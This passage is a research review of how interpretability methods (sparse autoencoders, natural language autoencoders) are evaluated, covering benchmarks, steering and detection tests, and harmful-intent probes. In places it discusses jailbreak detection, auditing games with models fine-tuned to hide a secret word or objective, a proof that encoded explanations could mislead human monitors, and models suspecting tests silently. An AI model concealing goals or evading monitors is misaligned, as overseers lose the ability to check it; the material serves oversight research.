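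Chanin did try a weaker check, damaging a real dictionary of about 16,000 units to see which scores reflected the damage. One damaged copy kept every unit's activity but shuffled the directions among the units. Another had random weights, with a threshold chosen so that about as many units were active as in the original.

| Score | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
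| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five units | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five units | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten units removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten units removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions had no effect on automated interpretability scores, which confirms that the test does not depend on them. The recipe feature would keep its score even if it were given the direction for Arabic script, although steering with it would no longer produce recipes. SCR and TPP did detect this damage, despite their faults.

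Random weights lowered the interpretability score by about 0.10, to 0.694, a drop many times the score's standard deviation in this test. That is close to the 0.714 that a judge gets on a typical SAEBench test by answering "no" to every passage. As with Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder, the test could distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. It is unknown whether it can distinguish a good dictionary from a fairly good one.

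### Real models with partly known features

Board games fall between synthetic data and ordinary text. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and other researchers tested dictionaries on models of chess and Othello, where a program can work out the true state of the board. They compared learned features with facts such as what is on a given square, and with simple strategic patterns. These facts have plain descriptions, so a game model could in principle also test context identification. Karvonen and colleagues later noted in SAEBench that the measures cannot be carried over to language models, because ordinary text has no board state to compare features with.

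Another approach is to build the right answer by hand for one narrow task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose the Mary-and-John task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives the drink. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the two first appear. For each value of an attribute, they computed a direction

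$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{average activation when the answer is Mary} - \text{average activation overall}$$

With a supervised dictionary, a researcher can change the answer from Mary to Anna inside the model by subtracting Mary's direction and adding Anna's. More than 80% of the time, these single swaps produced the same prediction as replacing the activation directly, which is good evidence that the model's activations separate these attributes.

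Makelov and colleagues then tested how close SAEs came to this standard. An algorithm chose which units to add and remove for each sentence, so an SAE was not penalized for dividing up the information in an unexpected way. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind could change the word order and, to a small extent, the correct name, but they needed more changes than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes, and did about as well as SAEs trained on the task sentences with their directions frozen at random values.

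Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in the final version of the paper, where newer Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the task could match the supervised dictionary in editing the attributes. At least part of the original shortfall therefore came from the SAEs they first used, which they had not tuned exhaustively.

In the 2024 experiments, SAEs also found many features for the correct name but few for the repeated one in a part of the model where both names affect the prediction. The correct name's directions were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs began to find more features for the repeated name. Scoring features individually could not have revealed this gap, since a judge could have given every feature in the original dictionary full marks despite it.

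Makelov and colleagues worry that concepts people choose, including those in the board-game tests, may not be the variables a model actually uses. They took their own attributes from an earlier study of how GPT-2 performs the task and checked them by editing the model. This makes the attributes a better standard for judging features than most, but there are only three, all for one kind of sentence, and each new task would need its own investigation.

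### How far synthetic results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions that add together, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in real models. Matryoshka does well despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit does poorly despite good reconstruction, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally, and supervised classifiers detect concepts better than SAEs do.

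This agreement is encouraging but partly circular. The evidence that Matryoshka dictionaries are better on real models comes from SAEBench, and it includes two metrics, SCR and TPP, that Chanin's audit advises researchers to avoid. Matryoshka also led on RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing, so some evidence remains without those two. But the synthetic model was designed to contain hierarchies of features, and the Matryoshka method suits specific concepts nested within general ones. If real models have fewer such hierarchies, its advantage could be smaller.

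Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set the number of features, their overlap or their correlations to match a real model, and that real networks may contain things nobody has thought to include. They estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows whether Gemma has that many.

Failures on synthetic data probably carry over to real models better than successes do. If a score ranks a perfect dictionary below ordinary ones in such a simple setting, that failure needs a good explanation before anyone trusts the score in a more complicated one, and SCR also had problems on Gemma. Sparse probing's success is weaker evidence because its synthetic tasks test for the same features that define the ground truth. On a real model, its tasks test for professions and programming languages, which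 may not be the variables the model uses.

### Checking one proxy against another

When known features are unavailable, researchers often validate a new score by showing that it agrees with an established one. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) did this in *CE-Bench* for a score that needs no language-model judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, the first story describes a brilliant computer that solves humanity's problems, and the second describes a useless device that sits in a dusty corner.

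For each pair, the tester averages every unit's activity over each story, giving $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score is the largest difference between the stories on any one unit, and the independence score is the largest departure of $V_1 + V_2$ from its average over all pairs. The final score adds the two and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of active units:

$$\text{CE-Bench} = C + I - \alpha S$$

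Gulko and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by comparing their scores with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 dictionaries. Without the penalty, the rank correlation was 0.55. It rose to 0.68 with $\alpha = 1$ and to 0.71 with $\alpha = 0.25$, which they adopted. The 0.71 comes from the same 48 dictionaries they used to choose the weight, so agreement on new ones might be lower. Adding the number of active units raised the correlation considerably, but they do not report how well that number would have correlated with SAEBench's scores on its own.

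CE-Bench is cheap to run and gives the same result every time. But Gulko and colleagues call the SAEBench scores "ground truth", although those scores measure how well GPT-4o mini predicts feature activity from explanations. They also left out Matryoshka dictionaries because they had no such scores for them, which excluded the design on which SAEBench's own measures disagree most.

Two proxies can agree because both track quality, or because both respond to something else, such as sparsity. Suppose SAEBench's interpretability score had a correlation of 0.71 with true feature quality, which nobody has shown. If CE-Bench has a correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench, its own correlation with quality, $r$, could be as low as

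$$r \ge 0.71 \times 0.71 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.71^2)(1 - 0.71^2)} \approx 0.01$$

The upper limit is 1. Even with that generous assumption, CE-Bench could be an excellent measure of feature quality or almost unrelated to it.

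## Whether a high score predicts usefulness

Researchers can also test whether features with high interpretability scores are better for practical tasks, such as steering a model or detecting a concept. If they were, the scores would be worth having for that reason alone. These tests also let researchers compare features with simpler methods that can attempt the same tasks, which most feature scores don't allow.

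### Ninety dictionaries compared

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports the most direct test. The researchers trained 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 units each, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to 820 active units per token. They gave each dictionary SAEBench's automated interpretability score, averaged over 1,000 features, and a steering score, averaged over 100 of those features.

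To measure steering, they add a feature's direction to the activation while the model answers ordinary instructions. A language-model judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads as fluent text ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two ratings gets an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a cake feature that only makes the model repeat "cake" gets a zero. The researchers choose the steering strength on five instructions and score the feature on five others.

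They then took every pair of dictionaries and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the answers:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Over 4,005 pairs of dictionaries, the Kendall rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, the more interpretable dictionary was better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

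The correlation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and had disappeared by 520 active units, where it was −0.22. Each figure is rough because it comes from only 15 dictionaries. The correlation averaged 0.17 over the six sparsity levels, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparser dictionaries doing better on both scores.

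Many features steer badly whatever their interpretability score, so the researchers looked for a way to select those that steer well. They amplified each feature and measured how much the probabilities of the model's likeliest next tokens changed. They then grouped features by the size of that change and, for each dictionary, kept the group that steered best. The table compares this method with no selection and with selection by Arad and colleagues' output score.

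| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in its table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Keeping the best of several groups would also raise the result a little even if the groups differed only by chance. Still, selection roughly doubled the steering score without using any information about when the features are active.

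After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to −0.07. In the October 2025 version, however, this figure relates interpretability to each dictionary's percentage gain in steering score, not to the score itself. If selection raises one dictionary from 0.20 to 0.36 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20, the more interpretable dictionary still steers much better, but its gain is 80% and the other's is 100%. The final version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* corrects this by using the steering score after selection, and still reports a correlation of about zero.

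All of these correlations are between averages for whole dictionaries. They would help someone choose a dictionary, but they don't show whether the higher-scoring of two features in the same dictionary will steer better.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

The steering score comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests individual concepts. The concepts are taken from Neuronpedia's explanations of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses without it. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

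The simplest alternative to SAEs was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. The researchers also tried a linear probe (a classifier trained on activations), a classifier based only on word counts, prompting the model to include the concept, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. They tried two ways of choosing an SAE feature, taking either the one whose explanation named the concept or the one that best detected the concept in the training examples.

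| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A direction's detection score was a poor guide to how well it steered the model. Choosing features by detection raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature.

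The 0.695 is also evidence against the explanations. The features supposedly represented the concepts in the test, yet many failed to distinguish new text about their concept from other text. Wu and colleagues partly accept this criticism, noting that Neuronpedia's explanations tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract patterns, so better explanations might improve the results. The detection task also wasn't very demanding, since counting words did almost as well as the best SAE feature.

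### How much better selection helps

Two later papers argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on the larger Gemma model without the features that had low output scores. SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods such as LoRA, which scored 0.602 and 0.580. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

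Much of the improvement did not come from the filter. Without filtering, the paper's own run already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the published scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a discarded concept.

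Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the explanations instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users attach tags such as "baseball", and looked for features that activate on posts with a given tag. They scored each match between a feature and a tag with a modified F1:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

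$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. The score therefore favours features that seldom activate on the wrong topic, even if they miss many posts on the right one.

After dropping rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Features that Jørgensen and Hansen had chosen based only on when the features activate also steered better than random ones, even with their original Neuronpedia explanations.

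This seems to contradict *AxBench*, where better detection didn't help. One likely reason is that *AxBench* fixed the concept and looked for a feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the features and tags and kept the few pairs that fitted best. A feature that matches a common topic with almost no false alarms may well steer towards it. This somewhat supports context scores at the very top of the range when people labelled the examples, but it doesn't help with a concept that has no such feature.

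They also found that very sparse dictionaries had little advantage, which differs from the pairwise study's result. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products. All these results are somewhat uncertain because the judge sometimes scored the concept zero when the text matched the label.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model towards it. Features with directions close to that of a trained probe steered about equally well, so a selection method can improve by including them.

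### Classifiers built from features

A filter for harmful requests only has to detect them, not steer the model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make better detectors than ordinary methods do. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. SAEBench's sparse probing scores compare dictionaries with each other on similar tasks, whereas this study compared SAE features with methods that need no dictionary.

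For each dataset, both methods started from Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text. The SAE method picked the 16 or 128 units whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on the activations directly.

With so many methods, one will do best on any given dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE classifiers added. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result on new data was slightly worse than with the baselines alone.

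The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a classifier using a few meaningful features should learn fewer false patterns than one using thousands of raw activations. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half the labels, and tested on a different kind of text from the training data. SAEs gave no average advantage under any of these conditions.

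A judge who sees only English text can miss that a feature's explanation is misleading. One feature, with the explanation "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature isn't active on the French phrase.

Another feature had the opposite problem. It detected whether a place was in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the explanations for a feature about Italy would have missed it.

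Explanations did help in one experiment. A language model read the explanations of eight features a classifier used and ranked the features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on changed text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses the change of text had caused.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on a single dataset, using each unit's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the SAE method's win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a better way to combine tokens too, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

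### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025 on one practical task, detecting users with harmful intent. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying with a harmful request, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

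Linear probes detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even on the new prompts. No single SAE feature was enough, even on the training data. A combination of about 20 was enough, and it also worked on new prompts from the same sources, but it did distinctly worse on the other sources and on jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent.

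The team's chat experiments also show that the interpretability score can fall while usefulness rises. In some runs, they reset a share of the SAE's units before training it further on chats. This could lower the automated interpretability score, but the resulting dictionary still detected harmful intent better than the original. Smith and colleagues suggest that the new units had not trained for long, and that the old units they replaced had raised the score without helping on this task.

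They also object to averaging the score over features chosen at random, because a few very active features can matter more than many rare ones. Suppose a dictionary has 99 units that score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, plus one that scores 0.5 and is active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.896. Weighted by how often each unit is active, it is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{99 \times 0.001 + 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

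which better describes what a reader would meet in a typical sentence.

The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. Their own result alone would not have persuaded them to do this, but other groups had found negative results on detection, steering and removing knowledge from models, and few positive results included a fair comparison with simpler methods. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless. Later that year, some of the same researchers released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models.

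### Predicting what an edit will do

Besides being used for steering and detection, a feature can serve as an explanation. A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different situation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs and two other tools help with such predictions.

One example is a function called randomNum(max, min) in some animation code. It returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused most of the mistakes.

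They collected thousands of such cases automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 read Gemma's responses to prompts that came mostly from real users, looked for unexpected behaviour and ran 10 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses each time. Each test item consists of a behaviour, an edit and the claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. With samples of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a change of more than about 25 points, so the claims counted as true are reliable. The false claims are plausible because they involve edits that Claude chose to test.

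The items' answer key therefore comes from experiments instead of opinions, much like a capability benchmark's. Filtering out vague, irreproducible or confounded cases left 1,294 claims in the Gemma test.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and gave the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it had only the transcript, and in the others it could also consult one tool up to five times. The SAE tool listed the 15 most active features on up to 32 tokens, with their Neuronpedia explanations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. The table gives the AUC for telling true claims from false ones.

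| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help on a second model, Qwen3 8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues allowed more tool calls and more tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, but the results didn't improve.

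The tools changed some of the predictors' answers. The SAE changed Opus's yes-or-no verdict on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". The NLA shifted verdicts in that direction more often, which made Opus less accurate on true claims (63%, down from 73%) and more accurate on false ones (81%, up from 74%).

In one case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that "xqc" appeared in the prompt only as that default.

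For the 479 true claims the researchers examined, the NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only three cases. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

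SAE explanations probably have the same weakness. An explanation such as "names of function parameters" could get a perfect detection score and still not help with randomNum, because anyone can see that the code contains parameter names. An explanation does well at context identification if it describes what is in the text, which the predictor here already had. The study did not compare high- and low-scoring features, though, so it can't show whether better-scoring features would have helped more.

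### Why the tools helped in auditing games

The researchers chose these three tools because similar ones had worked in auditing games. In these games, one team fine-tunes a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word or a concealed objective, and an auditor tries to discover it. Auditors with tools that read activations did clearly better than auditors without them.

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference arises because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual content in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. If a model has been fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", an auditor can look at the activation where the model's reply begins, list the active concepts and pick out any that the conversation doesn't mention. In randomNum, the cause is already in the prompt, and the hard part is working out which of the many things there matters.

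This account fits the evidence, but other explanations are possible. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, so a tool would also need to examine the model's weights. Or they may contain it, and current tools fail to extract it. The researchers also had to forbid steering and other interventions, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment itself. The study therefore did not test what happens when someone changes the features.

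Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score, either. In another part of the study, the researchers trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of these claims about their own behaviour. Both scored within 0.03 AUC of Opus reading the transcript. Reading the transcript may already come close to the best prediction possible without running the edit, which would leave little room for a tool to help.

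The researchers admit that the task itself has no practical use, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. They defend it as a stand-in for questions nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so, and they consider failure here a bad sign for those harder questions. It is a weaker sign than they suggest, because an unspoken suspicion would be present in the activations but absent from the transcript, which makes it more like the secret word than the parameter names.

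### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these comparisons give the rival method the concept in advance. Training a linear probe for harmful intent requires examples of harmful intent, and someone has to think of baseball before writing a prompt about it. An SAE trains without labels, so it can find concepts nobody was looking for. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes SAEs as a way to discover the concepts a model uses and calls the turn against them an overcorrection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods in *AxBench* need to know the concepts beforehand, and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

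There is some evidence that SAE features can help find problems in a dataset. Before training their detectors, Smith and colleagues used SAE features to look for differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. They found accidental formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, which a detector could have exploited. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited from the SAE analysis. They think they could have found the problems in other ways given more time.

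Kantamneni and colleagues used features to find problems in two datasets. One feature that separated human writing from ChatGPT's was mostly active on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. Another feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations did not always match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from the grammar dataset, their verdicts differed from 25% of the labels.

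In both cases, the researchers later used logistic regression to find the same problem. For example, they ran the classifier for AI writing over ordinary text and saw that it was most active on punctuation. SAEs still had some practical advantages. Explanations of the SAE features were already available online, and an SAE can split a difference into several separate features, while a classifier gives only one direction. The SAE feature was also more accurate than logistic regression on the grammar sentences that the dataset had mislabelled.

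Karvonen and colleagues question whether interpretability tools generate hypotheses that people wouldn't have had anyway. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and they tested only four cases. Someone would also still have to work out which of the three guesses is right, though according to the researchers' own results, the tools don't help much with that.

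The evidence for discovery is mostly anecdotal, and where researchers checked, a simpler method usually found the same thing. This does not refute the defence, because the researchers tried the simpler methods afterwards, when they knew what to look for, and nobody in these studies measured how long each approach would have taken from scratch. A fair test would be to plant several flaws in a dataset, give one group an SAE and another ordinary tools, and count how many flaws each group finds in a day.

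Interpretability scores would matter more in that test than in the others, because people browsing a dictionary rely on its explanations to decide where to look. A wrong explanation, like the one on the Italy feature, would cause them to miss a discovery. The scores would still not measure whether the dictionary has a feature for the flaw.

### Whether a task is the right test

Kantamneni and Engels argue in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that interpretability research should aim for measurable improvements on useful real-world tasks. They allow that future SAEs may achieve this even if current ones do not. A bad method can't easily look good on such tasks. For example, if a linear probe catches more harmful requests than another method, its advantage is hard to dispute.

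But a task result can be poor even when the features are right. Smith and colleagues note that Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. If so, the SAE would be correct to have no feature for it, and the linear probe would do well by combining many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also warn that even a complete set of true features might give classifiers only a mild advantage. An SAE could describe a model perfectly and still do worse than logistic regression on all 113 datasets.

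Features that do well on tasks aren't necessarily readable either. The linear probe in *AxBench* is an excellent detector, but it is only a list of weights, with no explanation of what else might activate it. Arad and colleagues' "hair" feature steered well even though the tokens that activated it had nothing to do with hair. If usefulness were the only standard, there would often be no reason to use interpretable features.

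Whether an interpretability score matters depends on how the feature will be used. A company that only wants to block harmful requests should count how many its filter catches and how many innocent users it blocks, and can ignore the score. If its staff need to predict whether the filter will still work in French or against a new jailbreak, they need to know what the feature responds to. An accurate explanation would help them, but a high-scoring explanation can still be wrong. "Mentions of living rooms" scored well in English and would have given them the wrong answer.

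## Scores for methods that describe activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a whole activation in a few sentences, without a dictionary. They were one of the tools that did not help to predict the effects of prompt edits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, along with a score that needs neither a judge nor a list of true features.

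An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. Training also teaches the verbaliser to write passages that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately.

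The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations. If always predicting the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and the rebuilt activations give 0.15, then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

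Without further training, copies of the model write nonsense about an activation, so the researchers first trained both halves of the NLA on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to the activation. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs of three Claude models, while a penalty kept the verbaliser's wording close to the style of the summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose.

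### What the reconstructor needs

Like mathematics benchmarks, FVE has the advantage of a known correct answer, which is the original activation. But a high FVE shows only that the reconstructor could work out from the text roughly which activation it came from. This is again a test of identification, like asking a judge to pick the passages that activate a feature.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that such a score can't certify what a person learns from the text. Suppose the verbaliser ($\mathrm{AV}$) swapped the words "bread" and "paint" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor ($\mathrm{AR}$) swapped them back before reading. If $\sigma$ stands for the swap, the round trip is

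$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

Every rebuilt activation and the FVE stay the same, but a person who reads about a paint recipe now believes something false. The proof covers any one-to-one rewriting of the texts, so no FVE threshold can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs have drifted this far from English, and the summaries and the penalty make such drift less likely.

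A text can also have a high FVE without containing any interpretation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original document. It reached an FVE of 0.64 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA given the activations at those 12 positions. The Claude figures come from different models and layers, so subtracting 0.64 from them would not be valid. But a baseline of this kind is more informative than the zero built into the formula.

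### Šekrst and Geld's objection

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can identify a state while only appearing to characterise it. Suppose an NLA outputs the explanation that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The listed words identify the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The remark about bad news characterises the state by giving its role in producing the output. If that remark adds nothing to the reconstruction, replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not lower the score. If the remark does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on how its words change the rebuilt activation, whether or not they are true.

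Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment that could have shown an explanation to be wrong. Anthropic researchers thought that Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". FVE does not test explanations in this way. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they would get the same FVE if the reconstructor recovered only Texas from each, although only the first helps a reader see how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

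The argument about what FVE can prove is sound, but its example about bad news is invented, so it does not establish how often real explanations get a state's role wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged that their training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they tested them in several other ways.

### The evidence from Claude

On five tests where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, the texts became more informative as FVE rose. Some gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so most of its ability came from the summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore mainly support the identifying part of an explanation. They are also a reason not to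 compare FVE across models, since the Opus NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests.

The researchers also deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, and that true claims help more because they are usually closest. They also note that all the deleted claims were about the input, so the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing. Their interpretation fits the data, but they still accept that true claims help reconstruction more on average. The link between truth and reconstruction is weak for individual claims, and the share of false claims stayed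 roughly flat during training, when one might have expected it to fall.

The steering tests come closer to checking how a state affects the model's output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the line break mentions a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit and related words in that text to describe a mouse, then rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited texts. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

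In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text produced a direction that made odd answers more common and worked better than a random direction. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test because the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

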